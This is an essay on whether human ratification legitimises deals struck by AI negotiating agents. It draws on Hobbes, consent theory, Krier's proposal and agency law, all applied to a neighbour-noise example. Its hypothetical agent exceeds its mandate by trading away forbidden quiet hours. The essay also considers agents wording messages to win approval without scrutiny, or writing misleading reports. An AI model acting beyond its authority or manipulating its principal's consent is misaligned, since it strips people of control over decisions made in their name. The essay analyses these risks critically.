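# Procedural legitimacy of outcomes negotiated by AI agents: human ratification and machine-generated justifications

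## What is at issue when AI agents negotiate and people approve?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal for someone by choosing and taking steps itself. Some agents now make offers, reject offers and close deals for a person or organisation, known as the agent's principal. Public bodies have begun to use related software to check applications against their rules. In both cases, a person may be involved only at the end, to approve a result they did not work out. The issue is whether that approval makes the result the person's own decision, and whether it gives anyone else a reason to accept it.

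Suppose Mara lives next to a building site. The builder wants to work late and would rather pay her than fight her objection, so her AI agent negotiates with the builder's AI agent. She gives her agent two limits: at least 2,000 euros in compensation, and no work after 22:00. The agents agree that the builder will pay 2,400 euros and may work until 23:00 on ten nights. Mara would get 400 euros more than her minimum but lose ten hours of quiet that she had told her agent not to trade away, or 40 euros for each hour. A neighbour on the other side of the site would hear the same noise, but nobody consulted him and he would get no compensation. The city still has to decide whether to permit the late work.

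The broken limit is plausible. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an account of a study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lists the concern that bargaining agents do not always follow their users' constraints. Mara also cannot infer much from the fact that there is a deal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for simulated principals, concludes that an agreement does not prove that an agent represented its principal faithfully.

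### Before, during and after

Mara can control her agent at three moments. The first is before the bargaining, when she gives it a mandate, meaning the permission and limits under which it acts. French law has had rules for mandates since 1804. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* explains that article 1984 of the Civil Code and those after it let one person give another the power to act in his or her name, and that the holder of the mandate can do nothing outside it. Under that rule, Mara's agent had no power to concede even one minute past 22:00. But the Code was written for persons, as Clubic points out, and an AI agent is not one.

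Mara can supervise while the agents bargain. Her agent could have stopped to ask her when the builder's agent proposed 23:00. But she uses an agent largely to save time, and each such question takes some of that time back. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on markets with AI agents, describes users as trading the quality of a decision against the effort of making it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is still considering how often a negotiating agent should check with its user, and whether agents should carry digitally signed documents that set out their instructions, according to a Financial Times report relayed in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*.

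After an agent negotiates a deal, the person it represents can ratify or refuse it only if someone has built that step into the process. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents closed real sales between employees with no human sign-off.

Authorisation and ratification are legal and moral ideas that are easy to confuse. Authorisation is an act by the principal that makes it right to treat another's action as her own. Mara authorised a deal at 2,000 euros or more with quiet after ten, but she did not authorise the deal she got. Ratification is approval given after the act, with the same effect as if the principal had authorised it from the start. So if Mara accepts on Friday a deal that the agents closed on Monday, it counts as hers from Monday, which could matter a lot to a builder who hired a night crew on Wednesday.

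Attribution differs from both because it is a legal rule that assigns an act to a person whether or not that person agreed to it. Suppose Mara never answers, but a court attributes the deal to her and holds her to it because the builder had good reason to rely on it. She may have to put up with the noise, but she has not authorised anything, and the court has not decided whether she ever consented.

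### The neighbour and the city

So far this is a private bargain that either side can walk away from, but the neighbour can't walk away from its effects. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of open problems, raises the question of whose consent governs the effects of an agent's actions on bystanders who never dealt with it. Mara's consent can hardly govern here, since she has no standing to agree to the loss of the neighbour's sleep.

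If anyone can decide for the neighbour, it is the city. The city's setting is different because it applies rules to people who cannot opt out of them. Unless he moves away, the neighbour is bound by its noise rules and its decision. Suppose the permit office also uses software, which checks the builder's application against the noise code and drafts a permit with a statement of reasons, and an official then signs the permit.

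Sequeira's *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* reports that the American cities of Baltimore, Denver and Los Angeles have recently launched AI tools that scan housing permit applications and flag errors. Some city officials told him that they mean to leave the final decision to human reviewers. Denver accepts only about 37 per cent of applications in the first round and hopes to reach 80 per cent with its new system, which it is buying under a five-year contract worth around 4.6 million dollars. Flor Alvidrez, the only council member to vote against the contract, cited the inaccuracy of AI systems and local architects' and developers' worry that the software may not cope with complex zoning codes and the peculiarities of a site. Honolulu made its checking tool, CivCheck, compulsory for residential permits from 1 September, according to Hawaii Public Radio's *How the AI tech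 required for residential permits works* (2026). Checking whether an application is complete is a more limited task than writing the reasons for a decision, but a busy office might move from the first to the second without much thought.

Unlike the city, Mara does not have to justify her decision. She may accept because she wants the money, or refuse because she dislikes the builder. An official who granted or refused permits for reasons like these would be abusing the office. Machine-written reasons are therefore mainly a problem for institutions, while Mara's problem is about consent.

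This is also why the quality of the deal cannot settle the matter. Procedural legitimacy is the standing an outcome has because of how it was reached. Even if the money is generous, ten nights is short, and Mara would have agreed at once had her agent asked, software still went past its limits to reach the deal, and a man who will lie awake had no part in it. If the city instead held a hearing where everyone affected spoke, and the official read the whole file and then approved a foolish timetable, that timetable might have more procedural legitimacy than the good deal. Mara can easily judge the 2,400 euros on her screen, but it is much harder for her to see how the agents arrived at that sum.

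Reasons for an outcome similarly fall into two kinds, explanations and justifications. Suppose the neighbour asks the city, "Why 23:00?" An explanation would describe how that hour was chosen. Perhaps the builder's agent offered 400 euros for it, Mara's agent ranked money above quiet, and the permit software found no rule against it. A justification would give grounds for accepting the hour, for example that late work on ten nights shortens the project by three weeks and the noise stays under the legal limit. The justification may be sound even if no official or program ever considered it. A neighbour who hears only the justification may well mistake it for the explanation.

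*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI negotiators, while they bargain, judge an agreement by whether it is justifiable to each party and to the institutions that enforce it, as well as by self-interest. Under that test, Mara's agent would have needed to justify the eleventh hour to her. Whether it would also have needed to justify it to the neighbour depends on whether he counts as a party, since he took no part in the bargain.

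### Krier's proposal

Consumers can already use agents of this kind. The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* describes Muse, a free app from Meta that can negotiate deals, complete transactions and make phone calls for its user. In 2025 Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, set out at length the more ambitious idea that such agents could take over much of what cities now do by regulation.

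Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining took little money or effort, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal and would not need a regulator. Bargaining is usually harder than that, because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. Economists call the money and effort this takes transaction costs. Krier argues that because these costs are so high, societies fall back on blunt rules, such as closing a street to traffic or leaving it open while residents breathe the fumes. AI agents could lower these costs enough for bargaining to replace many of the rules.

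Each person would have an "advocate", an agent that learns the person's preferences through many conversations and uses them to negotiate. If Mara had a child with asthma, her advocate would announce a higher price for diesel trucks entering her street. A delivery company's agent would compare that price with the cost of a detour and choose a route. For a woman in labour on her way to hospital, the price would fall to zero or below. Noise limits would likewise shift as bids come in.

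Building is harder, because one owner can hold out for an absurd sum. The developer in Krier's example must find a price that every homeowner will accept. Krier suggests that the homeowners form a bargaining club, in which each privately enters the lowest amount he or she would accept and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier claims that owners then do best to answer honestly, since an inflated figure may prevent the deal and does not raise the common payout. This seems to overlook the owner with the highest figure. If everyone must agree and everyone receives the same amount, that figure sets the price, so the owner who enters it can gain by inflating it, at some risk of losing the sale. Krier also proposes other remedies, including a recurring fee proportional to the price an owner claims and a requirement that any group that vetoes a project reimburse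 others for what they lose by the veto.

Krier keeps some decisions out of the market. Bargaining cannot begin until somebody has settled whether the builder has a right to make noise or Mara has a right to quiet, because that decides who pays whom. He acknowledges that it can also change the result, since a poor person may sell a right cheaply because she needs the cash, and people ask more to give up a right than they would pay to obtain it. He would start from the rights established by centuries of court decisions and leave changes to democratic politics. For what he calls community values, he wants negotiations in which each person counts equally, regardless of wealth. His example of such a value is neighbourhood character, although his own ugly-building case settles that with money. The state would still enforce contracts and would ban some deals outright, such as one to make a pathogen.

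Mara's neighbour would fare better in this scheme, since he would also have an advocate, paid for with a public voucher if necessary. But the scheme leaves almost no role for approval. In the traffic examples, the agents settle in a split second, in the background, and no resident reads the terms. Human control then depends almost entirely on the mandate, which here is a model of what the person wants. Krier admits that the hardest part is designing an agent that serves its user and producing evidence that it does.

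There is some reason to doubt that the model could be relied on so heavily. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* cites a theoretical result by Annie Liang about markets in which people look for a match. When personality has enough dimensions, meeting two people in person beats searching through infinitely many AI representations of people, because the errors in the representations build up faster than the benefits of scale. Liang's paper is about matching, and a price for late noise is simpler than a personality. Still, Mara's mandate had only two terms, and one of them no longer held by the end of the evening.

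### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, cites Krier's essay in *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme thesis by Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco, and borrows the essay's example of a truck that pays residents for its fumes. The thesis describes a future in which agents are "our faithful representatives", able to negotiate and verify on people's behalf. According to ARIA's programme page, the programme has nearly £50 million in funding. It includes an Arena, due to open in early 2027, where AI agents will run small businesses while rival teams win rewards for exposing their weaknesses.

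Obadia and Greco think such a future needs agents that match their users' preferences, are capable enough, and can coordinate with others with different aims. They fund work on coordination and leave the rest largely to industry, because they think progress is possible even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. They divide the work into four components. Requirement gathering turns a user's fuzzy wishes into a security policy, which states what the agent may do and disclose. Negotiation turns two such policies into a shared one. A security reasoner turns the shared policy into a protocol the agents can run. Finally, a report turns the record of events into a "succinct convincing statement" for the user.

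In Mara's case, she would give her mandate during requirement gathering and have the report in front of her when she ratifies. Supervision between these two steps is meant to shrink, since one of the programme's measures of success is that the tools work without regular human intervention. ARIA expects to put most of its effort into negotiation and the security reasoner, which leaves less for the two components that people interact with. A report could also be "convincing" and still mislead Mara, for example by leading with the 2,400 euros and barely mentioning the ten nights. The thesis does ask that users be able to inspect and verify what the agent reports, and it lists as an open question how agents will interact with existing institutions and who will decide the rules for the whole system.

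### The two questions

One question is under what conditions a person's ratification authorises an outcome that AI agents negotiated and she did not work out herself, so that others may rightly treat it as her own act. For Mara, the question is what she would have to know and be free to refuse before her acceptance made the 23:00 deal hers.

The other question is under what conditions an institution that applies rules to people who cannot opt out may rest its decision on a justification produced by a machine. The official with the drafted permit, for example, has to be able to answer the neighbour.

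## Can approval given afterwards authorise what one did not decide?

Chapter 16 of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), titled *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, describes how one person can come to own what another says and does. Hobbes takes his terms from the theatre. The actor speaks, and the author owns the words, even if he did not compose them. The author has given the actor authority, which for Hobbes is a right to do some act. When the actor then makes a covenant, it binds the author as much as if he had made it himself.

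Hobbes holds, though, that nobody is bound by a covenant an actor makes "against or beside the authority he gave", and that people who deal with an actor without knowing his authority do so at their own risk. So Mara was not the author of the deal on Monday, when her agent gave up the hour after 22:00. Hobbes adds that a covenant made on falsely claimed authority binds only the actor. A builder who has dealt with a dishonest lawyer can therefore seek compensation from the lawyer, but Mara's software has no money and cannot owe anyone anything, so the builder who dealt with it has no one to seek compensation from.

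Hobbes says in the chapter that children and the insane cannot be authors of what their guardians do for them, but they seem to become authors if they recover their reason and judge the act reasonable. So a later judgement might make someone the author of an act that is already over. But Hobbes is writing about people who could not have authorised anything at the time, whereas Mara could have done so if her agent had asked.

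The political theorist Hanna Pitkin called Hobbes's account of representation incomplete in *Hobbes's Concept of Representation—II* and developed the objection in her book *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She objected that authorisation alone does not determine how a representative must act. If Mara's agent had kept to both her limits and taken the first offer above 2,000 euros, it would have represented her, on Hobbes's definition, as well as an agent that held out for 3,000. Pitkin finds the opposite extreme in Edmund Burke. He thought interests were objective and that a representative could serve them, so what the people concerned had authorised might matter little.

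### The conditions of valid consent

Mara's approval on Friday would both permit the builder to make noise and adopt a deal that her agent had no power to make. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, separates these two effects. Consent gives permission, which removes a restriction on what someone may do, while authorisation transfers a power to act in the principal's place. The usual conditions of valid consent bear on both. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, asks in what respects a person must be informed, free and competent to give permission. The person must also be consenting to something definite.

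A person's competence can be impaired when they give the earlier answer or the later one. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) imagines someone who says no while sober but says yes while drunk a day later, a moment before the act. The sober answer seems to count for more, although it is older. Likewise, if two nights of drilling have kept Mara awake, the limits she set beforehand may deserve more weight than the yes she gives on Friday morning.

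She is better informed on Friday, however. Before the bargaining she knew only her own limits, and now she can read the sum, the hour and the number of nights. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that a person needs to understand only three things: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the other party wants her to consent to. The third requires both parties to share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change. On this account, Mara has to know that tapping "OK" accepts the deal, rather than confirming that she has seen it, and that she can still say no, but she does not have to know how the agents arrived at 2,400 euros.

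Understanding these three things is enough even if Mara's agent bargained badly. Suppose the builder's agent had offered 3,000 euros early on and Mara's agent had failed to notice. Mara would understand all three things and still approve a deal that she would have rejected had she known about the offer. Her approval would still be valid, as a sale is when the buyer would have paid more, which is often the case. Her complaint would be against whoever supplied such a poor agent, not against the builder.

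Approval given afterwards tends to be less free than consent given beforehand. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, requires binding consent to be free of coercion, undue influence, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage. Before Monday, Mara could decline to bargain and lose nothing. By Friday the builder has hired a crew, and refusing will not restore her lost sleep but may well start a quarrel. Reluctance alone does not invalidate consent. Chwang points out that he can consent to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant while wanting to go to his own. But a builder who starts work before asking has created some of the pressure on Mara to agree, and the more he has done by Friday, the less weight her approval carries.

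Someone who approves a finished deal also consents to specific terms, which a mandate may not set out. But there are some things a person cannot authorise either beforehand or afterwards. Garcia-Godinez notes that people can authorise only what they are entitled to do themselves, so someone who does not own a house cannot empower an estate agent to sell it. Likewise, Mara could not trade away the neighbour's quiet on Monday, and she still cannot on Friday. Hobbes saw a similar limit for crimes. In a passage of *Leviathan* included in a Pomona College handout, he writes that someone who authorises an act cannot accuse the person who carries it out, but that this does not excuse either of them to a third person they injured.

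### Forgiveness or commitment?

The debate about later consent grew out of one about paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, argued that a person's actual consent could justify such interference, including consent given afterwards. Most philosophers who discussed her idea rejected it.

They argue that Mara has a right to quiet after 22:00 until she gives it up. Suppose, leaving the permit aside, that the crew works until 23:00 on Wednesday and Thursday. If she has not given up her right by then, the builder wrongs her on those nights. Approving on Friday cannot change whether she had given it up by Wednesday, so, they conclude, it cannot make Wednesday's noise permissible. By approving, she can only forgive the builder or waive her complaint against him. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, found it "surpassingly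 mysterious" that someone could give up an earlier right by consenting later.

Chwang defends later consent by tying consent to an attitude of not minding. Someone who does not mind gives up the right to press charges or seek compensation. Chwang distinguishes this from gratitude. If a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and a scorpion happened to be inside it, the owner can be glad of the result and still demand payment for the wet belongings. Not minding is what matters when consent comes beforehand, and Chwang sees no reason why it should stop mattering when consent comes later. Under this test, Mara consents if she drops her claim about the lost hours, but merely being pleased with 2,400 euros is not enough.

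This concedes most of the sceptics' view, because by "waiver" they mean dropping a claim. Chwang even suggests, tentatively, that later consent may be a kind of forgiveness. The two sides still disagree about whether the act was permissible when the builder did it.

The sceptics object that lightning might strike Mara on Thursday before she can approve, so whether the builder acted rightly on Wednesday would depend on luck. Chwang answers that we can judge acts by the facts or by what people could reasonably expect, but we must use the same standard for prior and later consent. If the facts count, prior consent depends on luck too, since a meddler could trick a surgeon into believing that a patient had agreed. If reasonable expectations count, the surgeon acted rightly, and so did a builder who had good grounds to expect Mara's approval.

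Her approval on Friday does little to authorise the noise under either option. If her expected consent counts, the builder acted permissibly on Wednesday even if she refuses on Friday, and Chwang accepts that consent itself then strictly conveys no power. If her actual consent counts, nobody could have known on Wednesday whether the noise was permissible. Chwang finds this no stranger than getting a loan today because one will repay it later, but a loan is valid even if the borrower defaults. More generally, he argues that every objection to later consent applies equally to prior consent. This works well against the charge that people's later judgements are unreliable, since hope distorts their view of the future as much as nostalgia distorts their view of the past. It works less well against the objection that later consent comes after the act it is supposed to authorise.

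How much that point matters depends on what consent is for. Witmer-Rich (2011), in *It's Good to be Autonomous*, compares John Stuart Mill, who valued people's choices because people are the best judges of their own interests, with Joel Feinberg, who thought that each person is sovereign over her own life. On Mill's view, later consent makes sense because people know more about something after experiencing it, as Mara will know more about the noise after hearing it. On Feinberg's view, it comes too late, because she can no longer control whether the noise occurs. Witmer-Rich finds that American and British criminal law rejects later consent almost completely, and he takes this as a sign that the law protects control.

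He discusses an exception of sorts. In *Holsey v. State*, a Georgia case of 1908, a man had ridden another man's animal without permission. The owner let him choose between a whipping and paying, and he paid. Prosecutors charged him anyway. The appeal court overturned his conviction because the owner had given "ex post facto consent", but it confined the rule to private wrongs over property. An owner may therefore settle his own loss, but neither he nor Mara can settle a wrong to the public.

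Even if defenders of ratification lose the argument about Wednesday, they can say that Mara's approval adopts a commitment that binds her from Friday. This rests on three premises: people can bind themselves by saying so, they can bind themselves to terms that someone else worked out, and approving a deal whose terms one knows is a way of doing so. Laitinen, in *Normative Powers, Agency, and Time*, defends the first with a story about two strangers in a desert, far from any institution. One offers to fetch water for both, and the other gladly accepts. When the first comes back without any for his companion, he has broken an obligation that he created just by giving his word. Laitinen adds that promises would be pointless if they lapsed once the speaker stopped talking.

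Lindley (2023), in *Delegated Contract Formation*, draws a similar conclusion from contract law. He argues that when an agent makes an unauthorised deal, the other side's assent works like an offer that stays open only for a limited time. The builder has in effect been offering Mara 2,400 euros since Monday, and she accepts on Friday, so her approval doesn't need to apply retroactively.

If Mara says yes on Friday, she permits the eight remaining nights in advance, like anyone who agrees to noise before it starts, so the commitment view seems right about those nights. She only waives her complaint about the two nights that have passed, and there the sceptics seem right. Legal ratification goes further and treats the whole deal as authorised from Monday. DeMott, in *Ratification*, calls the doctrine useful in practice but "somewhat ragged" in theory.

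This matters a lot for agents that act fast. If Mara first hears of the deal after the tenth night, it is too late for her to permit the noise, and her approval is little more than forgiveness. The same is true in Krier's traffic examples, where the truck has passed before any resident could read the terms.

### Owning words that someone else wrote

Ordinary practice suggests that Mara can make the 23:00 term her own by approving it, and not merely put up with it, even though she did not decide on it. A tenant who signs a lease drafted by a lawyer is bound by it, although she could not have written a single clause. When legislators pass a bill that their staff wrote, it becomes the legislature's statute. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, gives the example of a treaty, which the United States enters when the Senate ratifies it. This is close to Mara's position, because the senators approve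 a finished text that other people negotiated. But they approve it before it binds the country, whereas her crew next door may already be at work.

A president who reads out a promise that a speechwriter wrote has made that promise. But if a man apologises to his wife in words that his lawyer wrote, she may fairly wonder whether he is sorry. Authorship matters for the apology because it is supposed to show what he thinks. Mara's deal only needs to settle who may do what, not show what she thinks about noise, so it can be hers even though she did not write it. An official's reasons for granting a permit may be more like the apology.

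In these cases the signer can also hold the drafter to account. Edlich and Vandieken, in *Acting on Behalf of Another*, describe a lawyer who negotiates in her client's place. She has discretion over how best to represent him, may disagree with him, and can even bind him by signing a contract. But she has agreed to serve him, and if she breaks that agreement she can lose her power to act for him.

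### When the drafter is a machine

Mara's agent has not agreed to anything. This is a serious gap on Garcia-Godinez's account, because he holds that a proxy must accept the role and cannot have it imposed. He also distinguishes proxies from mere instruments, such as a map that someone uses to show where he lives. Software that cannot accept a role would then be an instrument, and Monday's deal would be a text that two programs produced. If so, there was no earlier act on Mara's behalf for her to ratify, and her yes on Friday is the first act on her side. The commitment view is compatible with this, since people can adopt a text wherever it came from.

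However, she loses a reason for trust. People sign what their lawyers give them without reading every clause, partly because lawyers owe their clients loyalty. The company that supplies her agent could promise that loyalty instead. But the same company may also supply the builder's agent, and a human lawyer could not normally act for both sides of a bargain like this one.

Approval is also harder to rely on when the parties disagree about what a term means. Suppose the deal allows "work" until 23:00, and on Friday night lorries waiting to unload idle under Mara's window until 23:40. She and the builder may disagree about whether waiting counts as work. If two people had negotiated the deal, someone could ask them what they meant. Mara can ask her agent and will get a fluent answer, but the agent may have composed it on the spot, and the builder's agent may give a different one. *Understanding,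 Communication, and Consent* requires a shared understanding, which here must exist between Mara and the builder, although neither of them wrote the word. If they read it differently from the start, it is doubtful that she ever consented to the lorries. They could prevent this by discussing the term before she approves the deal, but they used agents largely to avoid such talks.

How the agent obtains her approval also matters. Chwang concedes that later consent is worthless if the person who interfered produced it by brainwashing, because that bypasses the subject's own reasoning. He leaves open which causes of consent are acceptable. An agent that has studied Mara's habits could learn which wording, sent at which hour, most reliably makes her tap "OK". This is much milder than brainwashing, but if the wording works by keeping her from thinking about the ten nights, it also bypasses her reasoning.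 The message would also come from the agent whose mistake she is judging.

The number of deals is also a problem. An agent could easily close forty small bargains a day over parking, parcels and noise, and Mara would have to spend her evenings reading them or approve them in bulk. Legislators can't read every page of every bill either, but their staff can write only so many bills.

### Blanket and hypothetical consent

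Approving in bulk is blanket consent, which Hobbes allows. He says that when people give a representative authority "without stint", everything the representative does counts as their own action. Pitkin's objection is strongest here, because no limit remains by which anyone could call the representative's conduct bad.

Suppose that at the end of each month Mara approves everything her agent has agreed to, without reading it. Her approval may work as a waiver, because people can forgive a debt without knowing its size. It is much weaker as a commitment, because she does not know what she is taking on. If one of the deals allows a year of drilling, it would be strange to call that her decision. A court might still hold her to the deal to protect the builder, but it would be attributing the deal to her, not finding that she had authorised it.

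Blanket consent given in advance also raises the question of whether Mara can withdraw it. Witmer-Rich reports that Feinberg would let people trade away even their future choices, since their lives belong to them. Witmer-Rich contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Joseph Raz, who values autonomy because making one's own choices is part of a good life. On that view, the state has reason not to enforce a promise to stop choosing. Under criminal law, people can mostly revoke advance consent even if they agreed not to, but borrowers can bind themselves to let a lender seize their property if they default. That exception is limited and gives people access to credit they could not otherwise get. Mara could defend a standing approval for small deals on similar grounds, but more easily if she can cancel it.

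Hypothetical consent means only that Mara would have agreed if someone had asked, so it involves no act of approval. A philosopher on AskPhilosophers applies this test to people who cannot express a view, and would allow an act if it is beyond reasonable doubt that they would consent to it. The test also suits Mill's example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Many philosophers distrust it outside such cases. Ronald Dworkin, for instance, argued that a hypothetical contract is not a contract.

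Even a very good prediction of Mara's answer is only evidence about her, and she has not done anything by being predictable. AI agents make relying on predicted approval tempting, because an agent with a detailed model of her could predict her answer to thousands of questions. Those predictions can help the agent decide what to propose, but they do not excuse it from asking her when she can be reached by phone and the noise does not start for two days.

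### Deference without consent

Raz also offers an account of authority that does not require consent, the service conception set out in *The Morality of Freedom*. On this account, one party normally has authority over a person if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by judging for herself. She then treats the directive as replacing her own weighing of those reasons. Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

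If Mara's agent reliably struck better bargains than she could, judged by her own need for money and sleep, she would have a reason to accept them. This justification is in some ways more honest than a ritual of approval, because nobody has to pretend that her tap on a screen was a considered decision. But it depends on evidence that the agent does serve her, and the agent has just sold an hour she told it to keep, which counts against it. The price of her own evenings may also be something she should decide herself, even if she decides badly.

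The view can explain why Mara should follow her agent, but it does not obviously explain why she owes the builder anything under the bargain. Her doctor may know better than she does that she should sell her flat and move somewhere quiet. But if the doctor found a buyer and agreed a price without her permission, the buyer could not hold her to the sale, however good it was, because she had not committed herself to it.

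Raz's account fits the city better. The neighbour never consented to the noise code, but the city can claim that residents do better under common limits on noise than if each builder and each sleeper judged for himself. Still, the neighbour has reason to defer to this particular permit only if the office's procedure reflects reasons that apply to him too, including his need for sleep. A deal between Mara's agent and the builder's does not show that it does, because neither agent was working for him.

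## When does the law bind a person to a deal an AI agent made?

Unlike philosophers, a court has to decide whether Mara's yes on Friday took effect from Wednesday, because the builder wants to know whether he has a contract. In common-law countries, where judges developed most of the law of agency, he can try to show that her agent had actual or apparent authority, or that Mara ratified the deal afterwards.

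The Restatement (Third) of Agency summarizes the American rules. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published it in 2006. Courts don't have to follow it, but they often do. Mara's builder pays in euros, but we'll assume that American law applies on her street.

Under section 2.01, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants the act done. This test is odd for software because it is unclear whether a program believes anything, but that hardly matters here. Mara had ruled out work after 22:00, so no reasonable reader of her instruction could think she wanted 23:00.

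Apparent authority depends on what the principal led the other side to believe. Suppose Mara had texted the builder, "My agent will settle this with yours." He could reasonably assume that the agent had power to settle the hours as well as the sum, and he couldn't see her private limits. The deal would then bind her from Monday, whatever she thought of it on Friday. Hobbes put the risk on people who deal with an actor without knowing his authority, whereas modern law shifts it to a principal who created a false impression. But the impression has to come from the principal, so the builder can't rely solely on the agent's own claim to have full powers.

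### The Restatement's rules on ratification

Suppose Mara never wrote to the builder, so he needs her to ratify the deal. Under section 4.01, she can do so in words or by conduct that others may reasonably take as consent.

DeMott, who as Reporter was in effect the Restatement's lead drafter, finds that American, English and French law all recognise a ratification that the principal kept to herself. Dutch law requires her to tell the third party, and German law requires her to tell either the third party or the agent. So if Mara taps "OK" and the message never leaves her phone, she may well have ratified the deal under American law but not under Dutch law. Under German law, it would depend on whether telling software counts as telling an agent.

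Section 4.02 makes ratification retroactive, but among its exceptions is one that protects a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss. In an illustration that DeMott cites, an agent lends out his principal's money without permission and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal can claim the money in the bankruptcy without releasing the agent from liability. Mara might similarly accept the late nights to avoid something worse and still bring a claim against her agent's supplier, subject to the terms she accepted when she signed up.

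Under Section 4.03, a person can ratify an act only if the actor acted, or claimed to act, as that person's agent. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case about a text-message advertisement that the firm AC Referral sent without authorisation. The plaintiff said that five defendants had ratified the message, but the court held that they could not have, because AC Referral was not their agent and had not claimed to be.

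English law is stricter about agents who conceal that they are acting for someone. In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant* (1901), a corn merchant named Roberts had permission to buy wheat jointly for himself and Keighley Maxsted, up to a set price. He agreed to buy wheat from Durant at a higher price and in his own name, although he privately meant it for both of them. Keighley Maxsted agreed to the purchase but then failed to take delivery. The House of Lords held that Durant could not enforce the contract against Keighley Maxsted, because they could not ratify a purchase that Roberts had not claimed to be making for anyone else.

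The Restatement rejects that rule and lets an undisclosed principal, one whose existence the third party has no notice of, choose whether to ratify. According to DeMott, English and South African law still don't allow this, and perhaps Scots law doesn't either. An AI agent that logs in with its user's password and writes as if it were the user could raise the same difficulty, since the other side doesn't know that an agent is involved. Unlike Durant, though, the other side does know the principal's name.

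Under section 4.04, the principal must have existed at the time of the act and must have legal capacity when she ratifies it. English and Scots law also require her to have had capacity at the time of the act. If a girl's agent rents her a flat a week before she turns eighteen, she could ratify the lease after her birthday under American law but not under English law.

Under section 4.05, Mara's ratification comes too late if the builder has already withdrawn, or if circumstances have changed so much that it would be unfair to hold him to the deal. DeMott explains the worry by comparing ratification to an option. The builder thinks he has a deal, while Mara can wait to see whether something better turns up and then decide. *Authorization By Ratification*, a textbook chapter, finds no injustice in this, because ratification only gives the third party what he thought he already had. That seems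 right about a builder who had no other plans, but less so about one who turned down another offer while he waited. AI agents make the option more valuable, because Mara's agent could canvass dozens of alternatives over the weekend.

The builder's options depend on the country. English law gives him no right to withdraw, because a later ratification applies retroactively and overrides his withdrawal. German law lets him demand an answer and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal. Belgian law sets no deadline for Mara, but a long silence can count as ratification.

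Under Section 4.06, a ratification does not bind a person who made it without knowing the material facts and was unaware that she lacked that knowledge. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model jury instruction for the western United States, sets a higher standard. It requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve, made with complete knowledge of all relevant events.

Section 4.07 rules out partial ratification, so a principal must accept a whole transaction or none of it. If she ratifies it, she is also responsible for how her agent obtained it. For example, if Mara's agent got the builder to agree by falsely claiming that she had already hired a lawyer, she takes on the legal consequences of that lie when she ratifies. DeMott reports that Dutch law is an exception because it may require a third party to accept a partial ratification to limit his own losses.

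Under section 4.08, a person may also lose the right to deny that she ratified a deal. If Mara gives the builder good reason to think she has accepted and he relies on that to his detriment, a court may hold her to the deal even if she never decided whether to accept it.

### Mara takes the money

Suppose that on Tuesday, before any night work, Mara gets a message on her phone that her agent has settled with the builder for 2,400 euros. The message leaves out the 23:00 term, and she accepts the payment. At 22:20 on Wednesday she hears drilling, opens the agent's record and finds the extra hour.

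Mara's acceptance of the money on Tuesday doesn't bind her, because she didn't know a material fact about the deal. Page writes in *Necessity Of Full Knowledge Of Facts*, part of a treatise on contracts, that a principal ratifies a sale by receiving money that he had no reason to think came from anywhere else. Mara knew the builder was paying her for a deal, but not that she had sold ten extra hours of drilling, which were plainly material because she had forbidden them. The result would be the same under *Section 2314* of the California Civil Code, which allows a person to rescind a ratification made "with an imperfect knowledge of the material facts".

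She might not be able to undo the ratification, because Page limits that right where others have acted on the ratification in good faith. If the builder hired his night crew only after seeing that she had taken the money, he could argue that she is too late, and section 4.08 might support him.

The wording of the message also matters. If it read "Settled within your limits", Mara had no idea that she was missing anything, and the knowledge rule protects her. If it read "Settled. Tap to see all six terms" and she didn't tap, she knew there were terms she hadn't read, and a court could find that she chose to take the risk. The rule therefore protects people whom an agent misleads much better than people who don't bother to read. It also gives the supplier, who designs the message, considerable influence over whether users can get out of their deals.

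By Wednesday night Mara knows about the hour. Under section 4.07, she can't keep the money and still have the crew stop at 22:00. The builder offered 2,400 euros for a package that included the hour, and he never agreed to pay that much for less. If she keeps the money knowing about the hour, her conduct suggests that she accepts the whole deal. If she wants her quiet back, she should return the 2,400 euros promptly and tell him why. She could also propose 2,400 euros for work until 22:00, but that would be a new offer, which he could refuse.

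Keeping money does not always count as acceptance, because, as DeMott notes, a principal may have an independent claim to it. If the builder had cracked Mara's garden wall and owed her 2,400 euros for the damage, she could plausibly say she kept the money as compensation for the wall.

*Siener v. Zeff*, a Colorado case from 2008, shows how specific a principal's consent has to be. A lawyer settled an injured man's car accident claim for 25,000 dollars without authority, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client then recovered the same amount from a state bar fund that protects clients against dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping the fund's money. The court held that this was unclear without further investigation of the facts, since nothing the client signed had indicated that taking the fund's money would approve the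 settlement.

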